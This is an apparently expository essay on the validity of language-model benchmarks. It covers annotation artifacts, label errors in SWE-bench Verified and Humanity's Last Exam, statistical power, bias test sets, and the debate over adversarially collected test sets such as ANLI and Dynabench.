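Bowman and Dahl's position is partly compatible with this, because they wanted each benchmark to cover one well-defined task in one variety of language and one subject area. But they also wanted to test fairly general skills, and their second condition requires some idea of which skills a task involves. They conceded that a suitable list of those skills might not exist for most tasks. Without one, it is hard to answer Raji and colleagues' complaint that the choice of examples is arbitrary.

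One possible reply is to look for statistical agreement between benchmarks, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) does. If models that do well on one mathematics test also do well on others, and the link to tests of other abilities is weaker, the mathematics tests probably measure the same underlying ability. This is better evidence than any single dataset can give, but it would not expose a flaw shared by all the tests, such as a multiple-choice format that gives away answers.

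Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The makers of 78.2% of the benchmarks had defined what they wanted to measure, but reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These percentages are approximate, because agreement between reviewers on a sample of 46 articles was only 0.52, where 1 is perfect.

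Artifacts also persist in newer formats. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone, the equivalent of a hypothesis-only classifier. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used set of four-option exam questions, where guessing gives 25%. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where guessing should give 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong answers for MMLU-Pro, and they were apparently easy to recognize as wrong. The model scored 83% on TruthfulQA v2, whose makers had cut the options to two after critics found a shortcut in the first version.

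Srikanth and Rudinger's caveat about partial-input baselines applies here too, and without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on the MMLU-Pro options.

Chandak and colleagues propose withholding the options, letting the model write an answer, and having a second model compare it with the correct one. They tried this on mathematics problems, where software can check the answers exactly. A small comparison model agreed almost perfectly with the software (0.97). Multiple-choice scoring agreed at only 0.26, mostly because the tested model picked the right option for problems it got wrong when it had to write the answer.

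In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), Brown, Yang and colleagues at NYU applied the same kind of check to questions about images and videos. A model may answer such a question without seeing the image or video because it already knows the answer, or because it can use patterns in the test. To separate the two, they trained a text-only model on four fifths of a test set, scored it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had scored every question. On VSI-Bench, whose questions are about rooms shown on video, training raised the score from 24.7% to 42.7%. More than half of the benchmark's counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU, which depends heavily on subject knowledge, training did not raise the score, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably by relying on what it already knew.

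The patterns in VSI-Bench matter because training data made from the same templates contains them too. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 such questions, its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Most of the apparent progress in understanding video therefore did not require the video. After hand-written filters removed the most predictable 54% of the questions, the gain without video fell to 11.7 points, while the gain with video was still 17.4.

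### Reliable labels

A test label can be bad because an annotator was careless, because the instructions were unclear, or because reasonable people disagree. Bowman and Dahl illustrated the last case by asking whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would probably say no, but some pedants and officials have argued that it does. Such disagreement is common. Bowman and Dahl cited one study in which 20% of examples from several NLI datasets were significantly ambiguous. In another, 36% of annotators' short answers in Natural Questions, a set of real user questions, differed significantly from the majority answer.

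Disagreement among annotators can make a model look better than people when it is not. Suppose that people agree on 80% of the examples and split 60 to 40 on the rest. Someone who gives their own reading will match the majority label on average 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 92% of the time. A model can learn from the training set which reading usually wins, and in principle score 100%. It would then score higher because it predicts the majority label, which the person was not trying to do.

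Collecting several labels for each example catches most careless labels. For real disagreements, Bowman and Dahl suggested either discarding the disputed examples or keeping them and having the model predict the distribution of people's labels, which requires many more labels per example. Discarding them is simpler but conflicts with the first condition for validity, because ambiguity is part of ordinary language. Multiple-choice tests can avoid this problem by offering a debatable answer alongside clearly wrong ones, so that any competent reader should still choose it.

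Even careful checking can leave many faults in a benchmark, as a later example from programming shows. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software. A model writes a fix for each problem, and hidden tests serve as the labels by checking whether the fix is correct. Before the release, experts reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three people on each. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems were still faulty.

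The real figure was higher. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. Most often, the tests required a detail that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions. If nobody could pass those 82 problems legitimately, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

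Some models passed faulty problems because they had seen the answers in training. In one case, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the problem description did not specify. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. A bad label combined with leaked answers is worse than either alone, because a model that has memorized the answer then outscores one that solves the problem correctly.

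OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that advice later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks were also broken. The best pass rate was 80.3%, so even if that model had solved every sound task, about ten of those points would still have come from broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found a related weakness in SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of the software reviewed fixes that had passed the tests and would not have accepted many of them into their projects.

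Checking is at least becoming easier. OpenAI used AI agents to find suspect tasks before engineers reviewed them. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes another way to find suspect questions for experts to review, and on nine popular benchmarks up to 84% of the questions it flagged were faulty.

### Statistical power

A benchmark has adequate statistical power if it is likely to detect a real difference between two models. Both models usually take the same test, so the only examples that help to separate them are those that exactly one of them gets right. Call the share of such examples $d$, the difference in accuracy $\delta$, and the number of examples $n$. The standard error of the measured difference is then roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

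$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,d}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84\,d}{\delta^2}$$

The formula agrees with a simulation by Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. In their example, two models differ on 10% of examples and one is 2 points better. The formula requires 1,960 examples, and they found that 2,000 gave nearly 80% power. With only 500 examples, power fell to about 25%, and the significant results exaggerated the true gain by a factor of 1.9 on average, because a gain this small reached significance only when the sample happened to overstate it.

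Bowman and Dahl were worried about what happens as models improve. Going from 80% to 81% accuracy removes a twentieth of the errors, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%. They wrote that the second improvement takes "two orders of magnitude more evaluation data" to detect, citing Card and colleagues. By the formula, the increase depends on how often the two models disagree:

| Assumption about disagreement | Examples needed, 80% to 81% | Examples needed, 98% to 98.1% | Increase |
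|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks in step with the error rate (5%, then 0.5%) | 3,920 | 39,200 | 10 times |
| Follows Card and colleagues' fit to GLUE results (12.5%, then 1.6%) | 9,800 | 125,000 | 13 times |
| Errors do not overlap at all at 98% (5%, then 3.9%) | 3,920 | 306,000 | 78 times |

A hundredfold increase would require disagreement to stay at 5%, which is impossible for models with error rates of 2% and 1.9%. The first two rows are more realistic than the third, because strong models tend to make the same mistakes. One order of magnitude is therefore a better estimate than two, but it still requires tens of thousands of test examples.

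Many benchmarks fell far short of even modest requirements for statistical power. Card and colleagues estimated that a new model had to beat the best one by 1.62 points on MRPC, a GLUE task with 1,725 test examples, for the comparison to have adequate power. Researchers had reported an average improvement of 0.63 points. Statistical tests remain rare, and Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or significance tests in only 16.0% of the benchmark articles they reviewed.

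Large test sets with reliable labels are expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimated that 500,000 NLI examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million. They assumed that writing an example takes one minute, that each label takes 45 seconds, and that workers earn $15 an hour. At those rates, an example takes 8.5 minutes and costs about $2.13. If researchers discard 10% of the examples because labelers disagree, they need to start with about 556,000, at a total cost of $1.18 million. Nearly 90% of that pays for labels. Bowman and Dahl thought the cost should be weighed against the research time and computing power that poor benchmarks waste.

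A smaller test can be enough if the questions are hard. One example is GPQA, which researchers at NYU, including Bowman, introduced in 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), other experts in the same field scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing gives 25%. The most widely used part, GPQA Diamond, addresses both reliability and difficulty by keeping only 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

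The small size did little harm at first, because GPT-4 scored 39% and later models improved on that by wide margins. But a score of 90% on 198 questions has a margin of error of about 4.2 points either way, and the top scores are now much closer than that. Vals AI, which tests models independently, has stopped running the benchmark on new models. In the final ranking in its *GPQA Diamond*, from September 2026, the leader has 95.45% and the model in tenth place 93.18%, a gap of four to five questions. Two models that disagree on 5% of the questions would have to be about 4.4 points apart for the test to separate them reliably. LLM Reference's *GPQA* lists a higher score, 96.4%, for Gemini 4 Argon in October.

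GPQA nevertheless lasted longer than many benchmarks. Epoch AI dates its saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after its release, and attributes its longevity to the expense and effort of having several experts review each question. This supports Bowman and Dahl's case for spending more on quality, but it also shows that a difficult benchmark loses statistical power once models improve enough to saturate it.

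### Social bias

The last criterion is that a benchmark should favour a model without harmful social biases over an otherwise equal model that has them. Ordinary test data can instead reward bias. If most of the doctors in the texts are men, for example, a model can gain points by assuming that "the doctor" is a man. Bowman and Dahl saw no way to guarantee that a dataset is free of such patterns, partly because no list of biases suits every place and period. Caste discrimination is legally recognized in India, but it also occurs in the United States, where researchers could easily overlook it. They accepted that choosing which biases to measure is a political decision, but argued that measuring none is also a political decision.

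Bowman and Dahl proposed auxiliary metrics, which are extra test sets, each written by experts to isolate one kind of bias. Researchers would run them alongside the main test and could add new ones as norms or uses changed. SuperGLUE already had one, based on the Winogender test set, which measures whether irrelevant information about gender affects a model's decision about whom a pronoun refers to. Researchers had to run it before they could see their other test results, but they did not have to publish the result, and most papers left it out. Bowman and Dahl blamed this on authors having no incentive to publish an unflattering number. They suggested that journals and conferences could require the figures, or that a leaderboard could show only a total that combines ability and bias.

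This remedy assumes that the bias tests are valid, which researchers soon questioned. In 2020 Nangia, Bowman and others at NYU released CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. It measures how often a language model assigns a higher likelihood to the more stereotypical sentence. In 2021 Blodgett and colleagues examined CrowS-Pairs, Winogender and two similar benchmarks. They found that the makers often had not stated clearly what they meant by a stereotype, and that many pairs contained ambiguities or unstated assumptions. A model might therefore score one sentence higher for reasons unrelated to bias.

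BBQ, which Parrish and others at NYU released soon afterwards, is designed to make errors easier to interpret. Each question comes in two versions. In one, the text does not contain the answer. For example, the text mentions a grandfather and a grandson, and the model is asked which of them was uncomfortable using a phone. The correct response is that nobody can tell, so a model that names the grandfather has relied on a stereotype. In the other, the text contains the answer, and researchers can check whether the model still gets it right when the answer contradicts the stereotype.

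## After 2021: the dispute over test sets built to defeat models

Bowman and Dahl wrote their criteria partly in response to a different remedy for saturated benchmarks, building the test from examples that a current model gets wrong. In adversarial filtering, researchers keep only the examples in an existing dataset that a chosen model, called the adversary, gets wrong. In adversarial data collection, people write new examples to fool the adversary and see its answers as they work. The Easy/Hard split of 2018 was an early form of filtering.

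### The case for a moving target

In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues built ANLI, the best-known adversarially collected NLI dataset, in three rounds. An online worker received a short passage and a label, and wrote a hypothesis that fit the label but might lead a model to predict a different one. The worker saw the model's answer and could keep trying until it was wrong, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. An example entered a test set only if at least two other people confirmed its label. The researchers then trained a stronger model, adding the new data, and started the next round. They used BERT in round 1 and groups of RoBERTa models in rounds 2 and 3.

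Fooling the model became harder. In round 1, 18% of the hypotheses were confirmed errors, compared with 8% in round 2. But the test sets contain only those errors, so scores on them stayed low even after models had trained on all three rounds as well as older NLI data:

| Model | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | ANLI round 1 (against BERT) | ANLI round 2 (against RoBERTa) | ANLI round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
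|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4% | 86.0% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 91.8% | 89.6% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 91.0% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

Random guessing would score 33%. Nie and colleagues argued that this method gives researchers a "moving post" instead of a fixed test that soon saturates, because they can always collect another round.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned the method into a public platform for NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. They pointed out that GLUE had saturated within a year, and argued that the average case is much less interesting than the worst case, because systems must handle the worst case when people rely on them in critical settings. The platform also reports how often people fool a model. Across the four tasks, 33% to 44% of the examples were confirmed model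 errors.

Kiela and colleagues answered several objections to their own proposal:

- **Unnatural data.** They called this "a real risk" and recommended combining adversarial examples with ordinary ones, preferably from natural text.
- **Going in circles.** Writers may concentrate on one weakness while newer models forget what earlier rounds taught. Researchers should therefore test on every round and on good fixed test sets too.
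- **Dependence on the adversary.** Using several different models as adversaries should reduce this. They admitted that nobody can include models that do not exist yet, and hoped that a varied group would be a good enough substitute.
- **Cost.** An ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. They were betting that the tests would last longer.

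### Bowman and Dahl's reply

Bowman and Dahl argued that a good test does not have to defeat current models, because an ordinary test can still separate strong models if it is hard or large enough. They also argued that examples can defeat a model without covering the skills the task requires, so a model's failure is not enough to show that a test is good.

The emphasis on the worst case has a similar weakness. Any model that makes mistakes will fail a test consisting entirely of its own mistakes, so a low score does not show how common they are. The rate at which people fool a model is more informative. ANLI and Dynabench both report it, but a leaderboard based on the finished test set omits it.

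A test set built from one model's errors can also reward new models for making different errors rather than fewer. Suppose the adversary gets 100 of 1,000 candidate examples wrong, and those 100 become the test. A new model that gets 50 of them right and makes no new errors has half the adversary's error rate on the candidates, but scores only 50% on the test. Another model that gets a different 100 candidates wrong is no more accurate than the adversary, but scores 100%. Bowman and Dahl worried that researchers might exploit this, for instance by avoiding the adversary's pretraining data so that their model makes different mistakes.

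ANLI's results show a milder version of the problem. In the table above, RoBERTa beats XLNet on SNLI, MultiNLI and round 1, but scores lower in the two rounds that targeted RoBERTa. The round 2 gap is too small to mean much on 1,000 test examples, but a comparison with BERT is clearer. The RoBERTa model behind the round 2 adversary scored 19.3% on that round's test set, while a BERT model that was worse on both SNLI and MultiNLI scored 32.6%.

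Bowman and Dahl also worried that these tests leave out skills the adversary has mastered, so a later model that lacks those skills isn't penalized. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) support this concern with a randomized experiment. They assigned online workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages either with or without a model to fool. Among 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in an ordinary set of the same size. The researchers suggested that BERT was already good at dates, which gave writers a reason to avoid them.

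Bowman and Dahl still saw a role for adversarial competitions, in which people try to fool each of several systems and organizers compare how hard it is to find valid examples that defeat each one. That way, the choice of test examples doesn't depend on a single model. They suggested holding such events periodically and using an ordinary benchmark day to day. Kiela and colleagues gave similar advice, recommending fixed test sets as well as adversarial rounds.

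### Filtering the same tests with 18 different models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested these concerns at NYU's Center for Data Science. They used AFLite, a filtering algorithm that Sakaguchi and colleagues had introduced in *WinoGrande* (2019). An earlier algorithm had to retrain a model on every pass, which is expensive with a large one. AFLite trains the large model only once:

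1. Train the adversary on a small part of the data and set that part aside. Use the adversary to convert every other example into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. Split those examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on the embeddings in one part and have it predict the labels in the other.
3. Give each example $i$ a predictability score:

$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions for } i}{\text{number of predictions for } i}$$

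4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as they reach a set threshold.
5. Repeat until few examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) presents AFLite as a way to remove artifacts that nobody has identified in advance. But AFLite cannot determine whether a label is predictable because of a give-away word or because the adversary has learned to make the inference, since the embedding draws on the whole example. The 2018 split had less of this problem because its classifier was not given the premise.

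Phang and colleagues changed the algorithm so that it filtered only the test examples and never trained on them. They used 18 pretrained models as adversaries in turn, then scored fully trained versions of all 18 on every filtered set. They did this for SNLI, MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the set filtered with the strongest adversary, a version of the DeBERTa model. The two multiple-choice sets also became harder, though most models still scored well above chance.

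The models' ranking changed with the adversary, especially on SNLI and MultiNLI. Phang and colleagues acknowledged that some of this is expected. When all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few examples can move a model several places. The top of the original ranking was also close, with four models scoring between 90.2% and 90.8% on the full MultiNLI set. On the multiple-choice sets, stronger models still tended to rank higher after filtering.

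When a model was tested on examples that its own pretrained version had filtered, it almost always fell several places in the ranking and never rose, which noise cannot easily explain. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. A test built this way is therefore unfair to the adversary (the model used for filtering) and to models derived from it.

Filtering also selected examples on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each SNLI and MultiNLI test example, and their average agreement on the remaining examples was lower when the adversary was stronger. The examples that AFLite deleted on its first pass had consistently high agreement. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They thought such examples could be useful if models had to predict the distribution of people's labels,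 but not if the majority label counted as the only right answer. Combining several adversaries might make the test less unfair to any one of them, but it would not solve this problem, which appeared with every adversary.

There is less evidence on adversarially collected tests, because few such datasets exist and the 18 models included only two of the adversaries used to build them. Without training on ANLI, most models scored around chance in rounds 2 and 3, while RoBERTa, the adversary, scored clearly below chance. Phang and colleagues concluded that adversarial tests can still be useful, but that researchers should try many models and should not use the adversary to measure how hard a test is.

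### Do more rounds produce better models?

Supporters of adversarial collection also hope that models will improve by training on each round's examples. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied this process mathematically and credited Bowman and Dahl's discussion as their inspiration. They assumed that researchers can always build a model with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on the current data, and that annotators then find all of its errors on the real task. The next round's data mixes the original data with the errors from every earlier round, and the final system is a majority vote of the models.

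The benefit of three rounds is easiest to see when the original data matches the real task:

- The first model is wrong on at most $\varepsilon$ of the examples.
- The second model's data is half original examples and half the first model's errors. Its error rate on the whole mixture is at most $\varepsilon$, so it is wrong on at most $2\varepsilon$ of either half. The first two models are therefore both wrong on at most $\varepsilon \times 2\varepsilon = 2\varepsilon^2$ of all examples.
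- The third model's data has three equal parts, and by the same reasoning it is wrong on at most $3\varepsilon$ of any part.

The majority vote fails only where at least two models are wrong. Adding the largest possible sizes of the three overlaps gives a total error of at most $6\varepsilon^2$, although the overlaps cannot all be that large at once. Ignoring the constant 6, an error of 10% would become about 1%. With the constant included, the calculation guarantees an error of at most 6% if the starting error is 10%, and at most 0.06% if it is 1%.

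Shirali and colleagues proved that in some cases the error never falls below $\varepsilon^2/8$, however many rounds are added. Each round adds examples that the latest model got wrong, so examples from earlier rounds make up a smaller share of the data, and new models can repeat old mistakes. In simulations on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the error also levelled off above zero. A more elaborate design, which combines the results of three linked three-round benchmarks, can reduce the error to order $\varepsilon^3$ but requires nine rounds of annotation.

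Wrong labels make the problem worse because they can be mistaken for model errors. Suppose a task has two labels, 4% of the examples are labelled at random, and a model is wrong on 1% of the rest. About half of the random labels will disagree with the model, so roughly two thirds of its apparent errors will be noise, and these examples go into the next round. Shirali and colleagues proved that when random labels are more common than the model's permitted error, they can eventually make up a substantial share of the benchmark's data.

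Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, found more encouraging results in a 20-round experiment. Online workers wrote hypotheses about ten paragraphs with no model involved, while trying to fool a fixed model, or while trying to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. The researchers then tested models on about 1,000 examples that experts had written without trying to fool a model.

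Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the updated adversary made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It scored 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the other model. People scored 93.2%. The adversarial data also had weaker artifacts. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 69.7% on it, compared with 75.4% on the ordinary data. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much, but Wallace and colleagues judged it worth the expense.

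This does not contradict the theory, which says only that later rounds may fail to help. But the gain was narrow. The training and test examples were based on the same ten paragraphs, and none of the three kinds of data improved accuracy on HANS or on MultiNLI's mismatched test set.

Kaushik and colleagues, who collected only one round of questions, found a similar limit. Training on questions that had fooled BERT raised RoBERTa's exact-match score by 9 points on an earlier test written to fool RoBERTa. But on 12 other question-answering datasets, ordinary training data was usually better. When used to train BERT, it was significantly better on nine, and by more than 10 points on six. Trying to fool a model seemed to matter more than succeeding, because training on a random sample of the questions from those attempts usually worked better than training on only the successful ones.

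### How to read a low score

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that researchers were using adversarial results to make models look weaker than they were. Bowman called absolute scores on adversarially collected tests "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". Even a careful person sometimes disagrees with the majority label, and would score 0% on a test made up only of those disagreements. Bowman treated using adversarially collected tests to compare models as a largely separate question.

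One paper cited ANLI as evidence that language models ignore negation, without mentioning that ANLI's test examples were chosen because models failed on them. Kiela and colleagues similarly took GPT-3's near-chance score on ANLI as evidence that models were still far from human performance. GPT-3 was not one of the models used to choose the examples, so its low score was not guaranteed, but the test still left out everything those models could do.

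Bowman also criticized papers that treated old failures as current ones. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage could fool question-answering models. The best model in that study scored 39 and 50 out of 100 on two versions of the test. By 2019, XLNet scored 69 and 77, yet later papers still cited the original result as if it described current systems. In a sample of ten papers analysing pretrained models at a 2021 conference, none studied a model released after summer 2019.

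Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He did not apply this rule to successes because, he argued, researchers routinely check whether new models repeat old successes but rarely check whether they repeat old failures. He agreed that hype was also harmful, but argued that understating what models can do makes researchers less credible to the people who deploy the models and leaves society less prepared for more capable systems.

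By this standard, the ANLI scores above show how models from 2018 and 2019 performed on tests designed to defeat two of those models, and are not evidence about the models of 2026.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Screening questions against current models has outlasted the NLI benchmarks. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of expert-level academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, screened its questions against leading models to make sure they were difficult. Unlike ANLI, it used several companies' models, which makes the test less dependent on the weaknesses of any one model.

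This kind of screening makes wrong answers in the key more common, for much the same reason as in Shirali and colleagues' theory. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. If the makers discard every question the models appear to get right, 190 sound questions remain, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct response to a faulty question does not match the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%, or to 34% if the models correctly answer 90% of the sound questions. Expert reviewers then have to catch errors in a set where they are much more common than in the original submissions.

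Dozens of auditors at Scale AI worked on the exam, but errors remained. In an audit published in July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) provides a corrected version of the exam and measures how faulty questions distort models' reported accuracy and calibration (how well their confidence matches their accuracy). It keeps a separate set of disputed questions for other researchers to help resolve.
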